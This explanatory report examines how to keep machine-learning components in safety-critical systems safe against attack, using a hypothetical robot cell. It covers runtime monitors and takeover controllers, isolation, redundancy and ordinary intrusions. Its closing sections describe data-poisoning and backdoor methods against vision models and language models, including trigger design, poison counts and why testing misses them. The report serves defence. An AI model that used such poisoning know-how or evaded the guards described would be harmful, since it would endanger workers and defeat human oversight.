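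Deleted files can often be recovered. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes a collision in Florida in April 2019 that killed a 22-year-old woman. The car sent its record of the crash to Tesla and then marked its own copy for deletion. In October 2024, a hacker working for the victims' lawyers found this copy within minutes in a duplicate of the Autopilot computer's memory. Marking a file for deletion only allows the computer to reuse the space, and nothing had overwritten the file in five years.

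The same hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access, and that the data from a similar crash could not be recovered today. Kühnapfel and colleagues also expect such analysis to become harder for outsiders, but their method for the previous generation of the hardware worked on the 2023 generation with few changes. Nobody in these cases used a scrapped unit to attack vehicles still on the road. The danger to the rest of a fleet is therefore inferred, but the inference is strong because a scrapped unit holds the same parameters as the units still in use, and its buyer has unlimited time to study it.

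ETSI's standard requires owners to delete data and configuration details securely when they decommission a system. It also requires secure disposal when they transfer a model or its training data to somebody else. For the robot cell, the factory would first revoke the computer's keys and change any passwords shared with other machines, then overwrite or physically destroy the storage. If the storage was encrypted from the start, destroying every copy of the key has much the same effect. Spare computers, test rigs and units sent away for repair need the same treatment.

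The factory should still keep some data. The NCSC advises owners to consider how long they may have to explain or defend actions based on a model's output, and whether they would need its parameters, training data or security logs to do so. If the arm has injured someone, investigators will want to know what input the detector received. An archived copy under strict access control can preserve this evidence after the factory has disposed of the computer. The lawyers in the Florida case had to get their evidence from a wrecked car's computer, where careful disposal would have erased it.

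## The view that safety should not depend on the learned component

Most threats to the robot cell are dangerous only because nothing else stops the arm when the detector misses a person. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a learned emergency brake with the same single-channel design, in which a fault in any element disables the whole function. It rates this design the weakest for both reliability and safety.

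The factory could add a light curtain, a row of light beams across the entrance, wired directly to the arm's power supply. Anything that broke a beam would stop the arm, which could not restart until somebody had checked that the cell was empty and pressed a button outside. The detector could still slow the arm as people approached, to avoid abrupt stops. But a poisoned model or a jacket that confuses the detector could at worst reduce production, because the light curtain would still stop the arm when someone entered.

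Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that attention has wrongly shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Bloomfield also co-wrote the paper with the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe", so the two views are compatible. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* recommends trusting learned components as little as possible and guarding them with simpler systems, some conventionally engineered and thoroughly checked. The alternative, making the model itself trustworthy through careful training and testing, is hard because nobody understands in detail how the model works.

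### When the guarantee holds whatever the model does

If safety rests on the guard, builders can retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this is true. In their scheme, a model proposes actions and a gate passes only those it has certified as safe. If the gate rejects a proposal, a separately certified fallback takes over. The probability of a safety violation during a run of T steps is then at most

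ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

Here ᾱₜ is an upper limit on the probability that the gate certifies an unsafe action at step t, and η is the risk left over in the engineers' proof that certified actions and the fallback are safe. Neither quantity depends on the model, so the sum is still a valid limit even if an attacker swaps the model during operation.

The proof requires that the model can control the motors only through the gate. The gate must also certify the permitted actions as a set instead of testing each proposal on its own. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, a model that makes another unsafe proposal after every rejection has a 40% chance of getting one through in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

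The risks also add up over time. A gate that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so each check's risk would have to stay below about 3 in 100 billion for the total to meet safety integrity level 2. Wan and colleagues point out that the gate can be a fixed calculation with no random errors of its own. All the statistical risk then lies in determining the system's state, such as where people are.

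### Limiters and takeover controllers

The simplest guard is a limiter, which blocks any output outside a safe range. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies one to a learned component that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. Engineers can place the strict safety requirements on the limiter, which is simple enough to develop to a high integrity level. But the limiter has to catch every dangerous failure of the model, or some of the safety requirements remain with the model.

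In the robot cell, a limiter could cap the arm's speed and keep it inside the marked area. It would not protect somebody standing there, since a command can stay within both limits and still drive the arm into a person. Tighter limits would catch more failures but leave the model less to do, a drawback that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also mentions. The templates keep machine learning out of the guards because it could make their behaviour impossible to verify.

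A takeover controller replaces the model's commands with its own. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, and Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built it for a small rover and for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. It works as follows:

1. A neural network controls the machine in normal operation.
2. A monitor continually compares the machine's state with a boundary that engineers have set in advance.
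3. When the state gets too close to the boundary, the monitor disconnects the network and connects a simple controller, which stops the machine or steadies it.
4. The monitor reconnects the network once it is safe to do so.

The boundary has to leave the simple controller enough room to recover. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculated the positions and speeds from which the simple controller could still bring the pole upright. They had no comparable equations for everything a rover might meet, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both machines, the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned controller, but switching back and forth between controllers can make a machine unstable if the designers are careless.

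In a car, the monitor has to detect obstacles that the model has missed. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a conventional algorithm that detects solid objects without identifying what they are. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

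This gives the car a maximum safe speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The lidar is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 80 km/h, ignoring any delay before braking. For an obstacle only 0.4 metres high, the guaranteed detection distance falls to 20 metres and the safe speed to about 50 km/h.

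An earlier version of this design braked for obstacles anywhere in view. To reduce needless braking, Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the model's lane detection, so it can ignore a car parked two lanes away. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee, which covers cases where only the obstacle detection is wrong. If the lane detection fails too, the risk is higher than in the earlier version. In their simulation, a single learned model supplied both outputs, so an attacker who poisoned that model might be able to corrupt both.

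Takeover designs are attractive partly because nobody can yet fully verify a realistic learned system. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), researchers who discussed the problem at Shonan, Japan, considered such designs a practical complement to testing and verification.

### Several detectors and a vote

Builders can also run several detectors and combine their outputs. If the arm stops whenever any detector detects a person, an attacker has to fool all of them, but every false alarm also stops the arm. A majority vote among three detectors reduces false alarms, but an attacker has to fool only two. If the arm stopped only when all the detectors detected a person, an attacker would have to fool only one.

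In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how often detectors make the same mistakes in a driving simulator. A single model missed or falsely reported about 19% of objects. When they added four models of different designs, the share that all five got wrong fell to about 4%. Giving the original model pictures from five cameras instead reduced the shared errors only to about 10%.

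Pairing closely related models helped little. At least one of two detectors from the YOLO family, a widely used series of designs, was wrong on 25% of objects, and both were wrong on about 16%. Each detector was therefore wrong on at most 25%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on at most about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). In the best pair, which combined two different designs, both detectors were wrong on about 7%. The experiment did not include an attacker, who would look for the errors the detectors share.

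### Isolation

A guard that runs on the same computer as the model is vulnerable to an intruder who gets in through the model's software. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the neural network and the guard in separate virtual machines on one chip. Heiser, an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney, makes the general argument for this separation in *No Safety without (Cyber-)Security!* (2020).

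Heiser's example is a heart pacemaker. Early models needed a few hundred lines of code to keep the patient alive. Modern ones have a radio so that doctors can adjust them, and the communication software can have hundreds of thousands of lines. At one to five faults per thousand lines, software of that size almost certainly contains faults an attacker can use. Heiser wants designers to assume that the attacker has already taken over the radio software, and to prevent that software from interfering with the part that controls the heartbeat. The operating system has to enforce this separation, so it must be at least as trustworthy as the part it protects.

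*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes an operating-system kernel of the same name, built for this purpose. A kernel is the core of an operating system that controls the hardware, and seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Its developers have proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. A program running on seL4 can use only the memory and communication channels for which it holds explicit permission. According to the seL4 Foundation, the proofs for 64-bit Arm processors now cover confidentiality as well as integrity. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024.

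The kernel can also limit each program's share of processor time, so a flood of images to the detector would not use up the time needed by the program that stops the arm. Heiser expects the proof for this version in 2027. The existing proofs apply to a single processor core and assume that the hardware works correctly, but an attacker with physical access may be able to make it fail.

Isolation stops an intruder in the detector's software from rewriting the controller, but it doesn't stop a poisoned detector from sending a false "nobody there" message through its permitted channel. The builders still need a limiter, a takeover controller or a second sensor to deal with false messages. A keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) makes the related point that a system can remain unpredictable even if every component behaves exactly as proved.

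### Advice from nine security agencies

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for operators of power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure. Much of the advice is consistent with the view that safety should not depend on the model. The agencies ask operators to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control for any process that uses AI, and to decide in advance how poor the AI's output may become before they switch. Staff should also practise working without the AI, because manual control only works if they remember how to operate the plant.

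The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, which should have no standing access to the plant network. For example, an AI system that predicts when a generator will need repair can work from exported measurements. An intruder who takes over the system can send engineers bad advice but has no direct connection to the generator. This arrangement does not suit a model that has to control equipment in real time.

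CISA and its partners want operators to limit what AI does in such active control without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. They say AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Their guidance is voluntary and does not rule out all machine learning.

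Human involvement works best when there is time to think. A person walking towards the robot arm covers the last two metres in little more than a second, too quickly for a supervisor to assess the image and decide. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a more suitable case, in which an AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and a human in the control room can override the prediction. An independent monitor and a voting stage check the AI, but the designers saw no need for a conventional backup because the safety function does not depend on the AI.

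### Functions with no simple substitute

A light curtain can protect the robot cell because it only has to detect that something has entered. If a conveyor carried parts through the same entrance, the arm would stop for every part unless the safeguard could tell parts from people, which would again require recognition.

A car's lidar can report a solid object 1.7 metres tall beside the road without showing whether it is a post or a pedestrian about to cross. A car that stopped for both could hardly drive through a town. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* acknowledges that guards often need AI to perceive their surroundings, and concludes that engineers must also work on making the learned parts trustworthy.

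Builders could add a second model that raises an alarm when the first receives an unfamiliar input. The National Academies recommend such novelty detectors but warn that they also make mistakes. A network tends to learn only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not detect a new kind of object that differs in other features.

Wan and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the gate's sensors give the same readings for an empty cell and an occupied one, a gate that allows movement 90% of the time when the cell is empty must also allow it 90% of the time when somebody is inside. A sensor that distinguishes the two cases can remove this limit, but better software cannot.

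The safeguard itself is also a target, as the Triton attackers showed when they reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. Physical separation may also be incomplete. Heiser points out that cars keep critical controls and entertainment on separate networks but connect them through gateways, which an attacker can take over. Keeping safety independent of the model therefore still requires security, but it leaves the builders much less to secure, since a hard-wired light curtain has far fewer openings for an intruder than a neural network with its training data and suppliers.

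### Redundancy under attack

Duplicate protection is vulnerable to common-cause failures. *GURU* (2026) reports that the nuclear industry's main common-cause concern with digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the usual defence is to use different designs.

Different designs can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. A recent study of AI-written programs had a similar result, and a majority vote among five of them brought less than half the gain expected from independent failures.

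*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that gaps and ambiguities in a shared specification are an important source of such common faults. A learned component's specification is its training data, so two detectors with different designs may learn the same backdoor if trained on the same poisoned images.

The effect on the calculation can be large. In the earlier example, two detectors that each miss one person in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent. If one entry in 10,000 is an attack that defeats both detectors half the time, then 100 million entries include 10,000 attacks, of which 5,000 succeed. Accidental double misses add only about 100, so the joint rate is about 51 in a million, some fifty times what the builders calculated.

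More accurate detectors would barely help. If each missed only one person in 10,000, accidental double misses would fall from 100 to 1, but the 5,000 successful attacks would remain. Nobody can measure the attack rate in advance, and in most factories it is probably much lower than assumed here. But accidental double misses would outnumber successful attacks only if attacks were rarer than one in 500,000 entries.

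### Different sensors, different data and lower speeds

Defenders of redundancy can reply that the protections should have as little in common as possible. If the builders add a light curtain that fails once in 1,000 entries and the attack on the cameras doesn't affect it, about five people in 100 million entries get past all three protections. If the attackers can also disable the curtain in one attack out of ten, the number rises to about 500, a tenth of the number without the curtain.

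Using different sensors helps less if the same model processes their data. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate branches for camera and lidar data, so that a car can keep driving when one sensor fails. In the suggested implementation, software converts the lidar data into an image, and a single vision model processes both this image and the camera data. A backdoor in that model could therefore affect both branches. The proposal is still a concept, and Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying that the branches are independent to future work.

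Training each detector on separately collected data makes it harder to poison both. The National Academies want a separate team to collect the test data, and builders could also have a separate team collect the second detector's training data. They would have to check that the two detectors' teams don't buy labels from the same supplier or start from the same pretrained model.

Another reply is to accept lower performance from the machine. The National Academies suggest that a car that cannot identify an object ahead should slow down and check again from closer range. This helps only if the system detects its own uncertainty, and a successful attack may cause the model to be wrong with high confidence. A permanently lower speed avoids this problem. Halving the robot arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, whatever the detector reports, but the factory then produces less.

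Builders can also restrict where the machine operates. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the sensors work correctly and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It could therefore apply on a motorway with a barrier between opposing traffic, but it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

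## The view that ordinary intrusions deserve more attention than manipulated data

Some security researchers and plant engineers think poisoned data and manipulated inputs get too much attention, because attackers have easier ways to do harm. They don't deny that such attacks work in a laboratory. But a factory may, for example, pay experts to harden its detector against jackets designed to fool it while one of its controllers still has the default password.

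### Attackers take the cheapest route

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make an economic argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The gradients in the title guide the search for a deceptive input when an attacker has a copy of the model. Any attack succeeds with enough resources, so a defence can only increase the resources it requires. Attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources to reach their goal, so defenders should deal with the most likely attacks first.

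A security company gave the researchers data from a working deep-learning detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The researchers examined these by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found decades-old tricks.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Research papers usually count attempts, which leaves out people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave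 a cost in money, and none counted human work.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about software that looks for intruders in network traffic. Real attackers don't have the model's parameters and usually can't test inputs on it. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes that an attacker makes without knowing anything about the model.

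This evidence counts against elaborate attacks much more than against manipulated inputs in general. The phishing pages used old tricks, but they were still manipulated inputs, and they still confused a modern detector. In the robot cell, an attacker can switch off a lamp or dazzle the camera without computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues also ended their conference talk by admitting that they could not yet prove the claim in their title.

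### What practitioners report

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, and four described other ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The remaining nine answers were too vague to classify.

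Two of the five cases were image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In a third, job seekers gamed a recruitment system. The last two were poisoning cases, one of which was described only vaguely. In the other, a partner's employees, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

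A later survey of 271 practitioners helps explain why such reports are rare. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, found that 72% gave outsiders no access to their training data. Only 4% let outsiders both obtain the model and send it inputs, which many published attacks require. But another 35% let outsiders send inputs without giving them the model, so trial-and-error attacks were possible in many more firms.

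The newest figures come from IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), which surveyed 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% in the previous survey (IBM, 2025). The most common causes were in the surrounding systems: compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls.

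This largely supports the sceptics, although the most expensive AI incidents were model inversion and prompt injection, at about $6 million each. IBM sells security products, and its survey covers only organisations that had suffered a breach. It also measures financial losses, so it provides little evidence about machines that could injure someone.

One survey offers evidence against this view. IO (2025), a company that sells software for managing security compliance, reports that 26% of the British and American organisations it surveyed had suffered data poisoning in the past year. In the 2022 survey, 2 of 139 respondents described poisoning. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap is still hard to explain. Ordinary bad data can look like sabotage, so a manager's report of poisoning on a questionnaire does not confirm an attack.

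### Zones in an industrial plant

Plant engineers can extend this argument with IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Under these standards, they divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and allow traffic between zones only through controlled connections called conduits. In the robot cell, the detector's computer would accept images from the camera and send results to the controller, and a firewall would block almost all other traffic.

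An intruder would have to be inside the zone to reach the model, and from there could raise the threshold or reprogram the controller, which is much easier than building a backdoor. Attacking the model would therefore add little to what the intruder could do. Even a completely corrupted model could send only the messages that the conduit allows.

This is a good argument for a model that predicts when a motor will need repair. It is weaker for the robot cell, because the conduit would still let through a false "nobody there" message. Zoning also leaves two routes open to attackers. Many people walk through the workshop that the camera films, and the builders trained the model elsewhere before bringing it into the zone as an approved file.

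### Attacks on power and water

Recent attacks on infrastructure show what intruders achieve without poisoned training data or manipulated inputs. On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national incident-response team, covers most of the sites. The team's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds a second heat and power plant.

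In April, the US environmental regulator, EPA (2026), and three other agencies warned of Iranian-affiliated attacks on water systems. On 30 July, CISA (2026) reported a significant increase in attacks on the sector's programmable controllers, without naming an attacker. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), published the same day, lists some of the physical effects.

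| Target | Way in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 Polish wind and solar farms | Internet-facing remote-access devices without a second login factor, then default passwords on the equipment behind them | Grid operators lost contact with the sites, but generation continued |
| Polish plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers | Remote-access accounts without a second login factor | Security software blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data |
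| Polish plant supplying heat to about 50,000 people | A mobile router at a wind farm, then a controller with a default password | A turbine and the water treatment system stopped briefly, but customers kept their heat and electricity |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet, many through mobile modems | Operators lost access and ran plants by hand; some areas had boil-water notices, low pressure or flooding |

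No step in these attacks depended on a learned component. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed systems in July, though not all of them were necessarily damaged. CISA recommends changing default passwords but does not say that the attackers used them, so exposure to the internet is the better-documented weakness in the American attacks.

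The Polish attacks give less reason to rely on network zones. The wind and solar farms often had separate network segments, but at each site one device was both the remote-access gateway and the firewall. Attackers who controlled it could give themselves access to every segment. The smaller heat and power plant was exposed through a private mobile network that the grid operator ran. CERT Polska now advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted.

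In two cases, the attackers used a default password to delete files from protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults, and the relays shut down. Like the Triton attackers, they reached protective equipment through an ordinary intrusion. CERT Polska notes that the account the attackers used would have been disabled automatically if the owners had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

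### Confirmed attacks on safety-related AI

The corresponding record for learned components is almost empty. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and by February 2023 had found no real incident caused by an adversarial example. The 2022 survey adds the two vehicle errors, which nobody confirmed as attacks, and the Polish and American cases add nothing. Together, these sources contain no confirmed cases of poisoned data or manipulated inputs used against a safety-related AI system. However, the database search is nearly four years old, so this is not a current worldwide count.

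*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collects 32 security incidents involving AI of all kinds. Many happened because people neglected ordinary good practice, as the sceptics would expect. But Grosse and colleagues complain that published accounts leave out crucial information about the company and its application, which makes it hard to work out what the attackers wanted.

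### Why missing reports prove little

The count of zero incidents would be stronger evidence if people had been looking for them. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, observed that nobody had proposed a way to collect such incidents. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a study in which 24% of practitioners had never heard of any of the common attacks it named. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues tried to find out whether practitioners would notice an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to use.

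Even a conspicuous attack can be mistaken for an accident. A contractor was doing maintenance at the smaller Polish plant when the turbine stopped, and the plant initially assumed that the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. It notified CERT Polska for information only. The analysts suspected an attack because they knew about the other attacks, and they needed more than three months to reconstruct it. If a detector failed to detect a person once, investigators would have far less evidence to examine.

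Suppose investigators would recognise one poisoning attack in twenty. The chance that they had recognised none would be about 60% after ten attacks (0.95¹⁰) and below 1% after a hundred. On that assumption, the lack of recognised attacks is decent evidence that such attacks are not common, but poor evidence that there are none. It is no evidence about backdoors that nobody has triggered yet, since these have not caused an accident.

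### Intrusion as a way to poison data

The sceptics' distinction between ordinary intrusions and manipulated data also blurs in practice. Most firms keep outsiders away from their training data, so a stolen password may be the easiest way to poison it. Changing the passwords after such an intrusion would not repair the model.

Recovery is also harder when a detector has been poisoned. At the smaller Polish plant, the operators reset the controllers, reloaded backups of the control programs, and soon had the plant running again. Doing the same with a poisoned detector might well restore the backdoor, because the backup would contain it too.

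Securing passwords hinders both kinds of attack, so a sceptic can still argue for doing that first. But it would not have stopped the resentful labellers in the 2022 survey, who needed only their own passwords, and it does not protect data that a firm gathers from outside. Among the practitioners in the 2023 survey whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47% used no public data, but 17% took more than half of their data from public sources.

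### What attacks cost

If attackers take the easiest route, defensive priorities should change as attacks become easier or harder. IBM reports that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches in its 2026 survey, 56% more than a year earlier, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026), from the security company Sophos, finds that AI helps attackers carry out familiar operations faster, but that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack is limited. So far, AI seems to have made ordinary intrusions easier, which strengthens the case for dealing with them first.

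Neither IBM nor Sophos gives a figure for how AI changes the cost of poisoning a data set or designing a manipulated input, but there is some reason to expect a large drop. Researchers had overlooked the cost of skilled people's time in the phishing contest, and AI agents can now do much of that kind of work. If a specialised attack takes an afternoon of computing instead of weeks of expert effort, the economic argument against it is much weaker.

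The easiest attack also depends on the attacker's goal and access. The Triton attackers wrote malware for one manufacturer's safety controllers, although there were easier ways to stop a plant. Someone who wants an injury to look like an accident might avoid an intrusion that leaves locked controllers and changed passwords. For a worker with no network access, the easiest way to attack the robot cell is probably to switch off the lights.

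The cell's builders could reasonably start with the exposed modem, the default password and the unprotected threshold, as the sceptics advise. The lamp and the store of training images should come next, because tampering with either takes little skill. Defences against the specially designed jacket can wait longer, unless the builders expect a patient attacker or designing such a jacket becomes easier.

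## How much training data an attacker must control

The builders of the robot cell need to protect their training images early only if an attacker with access to the images could do harm by changing a realistic number of them. Researchers used to give that number as a percentage of the training data. For backdoors, a percentage now looks like the wrong measure, and the number of poisoned examples needed can be surprisingly small. But most of the evidence comes from language models trained on public web pages, which are a very different target from a factory's own photographs of its workshop.

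### The developer's choice and the attacker's choice

Training searches for the parameters with the lowest loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the labels. Let C be the clean data, P the poison, and ℓ(θ; x, y) the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x with label y. The developer ends up with

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ_C ℓ(θ; x, y) + Σ_P ℓ(θ; x, y)

without knowing which examples belong to P. The attacker chooses P, within a limit on its size, to make

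A(θ*(P))

as large as possible. A stands for whatever the attacker wants from the finished model, such as a high probability that the detector misses a person with a certain emblem.

Finding an exact solution would take a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to train a new model to evaluate each choice of P. In most of the experiments below, the researchers instead add examples of the behaviour they want and rely on ordinary training to make the model copy it.

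### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Some attackers may only want to make a model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how much worse language models predict clean text when part of their training text is corrupted. It writes the developer's loss as (1 − ε) times the loss on clean data plus ε times the loss on poison, where ε is the poison's share of the training data.

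The best clean parameters minimize the loss on clean data, so a small step away from them barely raises it. If the loss is smooth there, the poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, the poison's share of the training data, and the damage grows with ε². A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. In the models that Halder and colleagues trained, the damage still depended on the poison's share, but it followed a different, non-integer power of ε that changed with model size and training time. This is a modest threat to the robot cell, because the attack takes a lot of bad data and the detector would then do badly in ordinary tests.

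In a targeted attack, the model makes a chosen error on ordinary inputs, with no trigger. For example, the detector might miss people who are lying down. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) mentions an earlier experiment in which several parties trained a model together. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the model misclassify one category 99% of the time. The paper points out that a test set would probably expose such a model. A backdoor avoids this problem because the error appears only with the trigger, and the attacker can choose a trigger that the testers are unlikely to have.

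### Why test accuracy stays high

In the IET's example of the poisoned face-recognition system, an unauthorised person in sunglasses gets into a hazardous facility. The error rate that testers measure is

(1 − p) × e + p × b

where p is the share of test images that contain the trigger, e is the error rate on ordinary images and b is the error rate on images with the trigger. Suppose the trigger is one unusual pair of sunglasses with green frames. If nobody in the test photographs wears them, p is zero and b has no effect on the result, however large it is. Even if ten of 5,000 photographs showed the green frames and the system failed on all ten, the error rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary sunglasses would be a riskier choice for the attacker, because the test set may well include staff who wear them.

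A large network can usually learn a backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor into a network that reads handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. Some of the network's filters responded specifically to these pixels. In the attacks that made the network misread one chosen digit as another, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

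They then took stop signs from a set of 8,612 images of American road signs, added a small sticker to each, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting detector mistook more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. It also misread a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

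The attack did more damage to some types of sign than the averages show. When the sticker showed a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which might have made a tester suspicious if they had checked each type of sign separately. The attacker in this experiment also controlled the whole training process, as if a customer had outsourced it. In the digit experiment, the attack worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but neither experiment establishes the smallest share that an attacker who can change only the data would need to poison.

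### Poison with correct labels

The stop signs had false labels, so a careful annotator could have found them. Attacks that need no false labels soon followed *BadNets*, such as the one in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019). The attacker adds a pattern to images of one category and leaves their labels unchanged. The model learns to treat the pattern as evidence for that category wherever the pattern appears.

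In the robot cell, an attacker could place the pattern on the floor in pictures of the empty cell, which the annotators would correctly leave without boxes. The detector might then treat a person wearing the pattern as empty floor. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because the labels are correct.

This method is probably less efficient than deleting boxes. A model can recognise an empty floor without the pattern, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern. But a missing box round an obvious person produces a large loss until the model learns a feature that distinguishes that person from the others.

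### Why more clean data may not help

Suppose n training images each show a correctly boxed person with a certain emblem, and an attacker adds m images of such people without boxes. Under the loss function that developers commonly use for classification, the score that minimizes the loss for a person with the emblem is n/(n + m), the fraction of these images that have a box.

| Clean images | Of these, with the emblem | Poisoned images | Poison's share of the whole set | Best score for a person with the emblem |
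|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 50 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 50 | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 50 | 0.005% | 0.8 |

In this idealised calculation, a hundred times as much clean data makes no difference unless some of it contains the emblem. The poisoned images' share of the whole training set can therefore be a misleading measure. The calculation doesn't predict how many poisoned images the attacker needs, because a real detector also learns from people without the emblem and needs enough poisoned examples to treat the emblem as an exception.

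### Gibberish from 250 documents

Web data gave this question practical importance. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes a weakness of image collections that contain only captions and web addresses, which each developer uses to download the pictures again. If a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60.

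In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. If so, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, since even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all.

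A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 indicated noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

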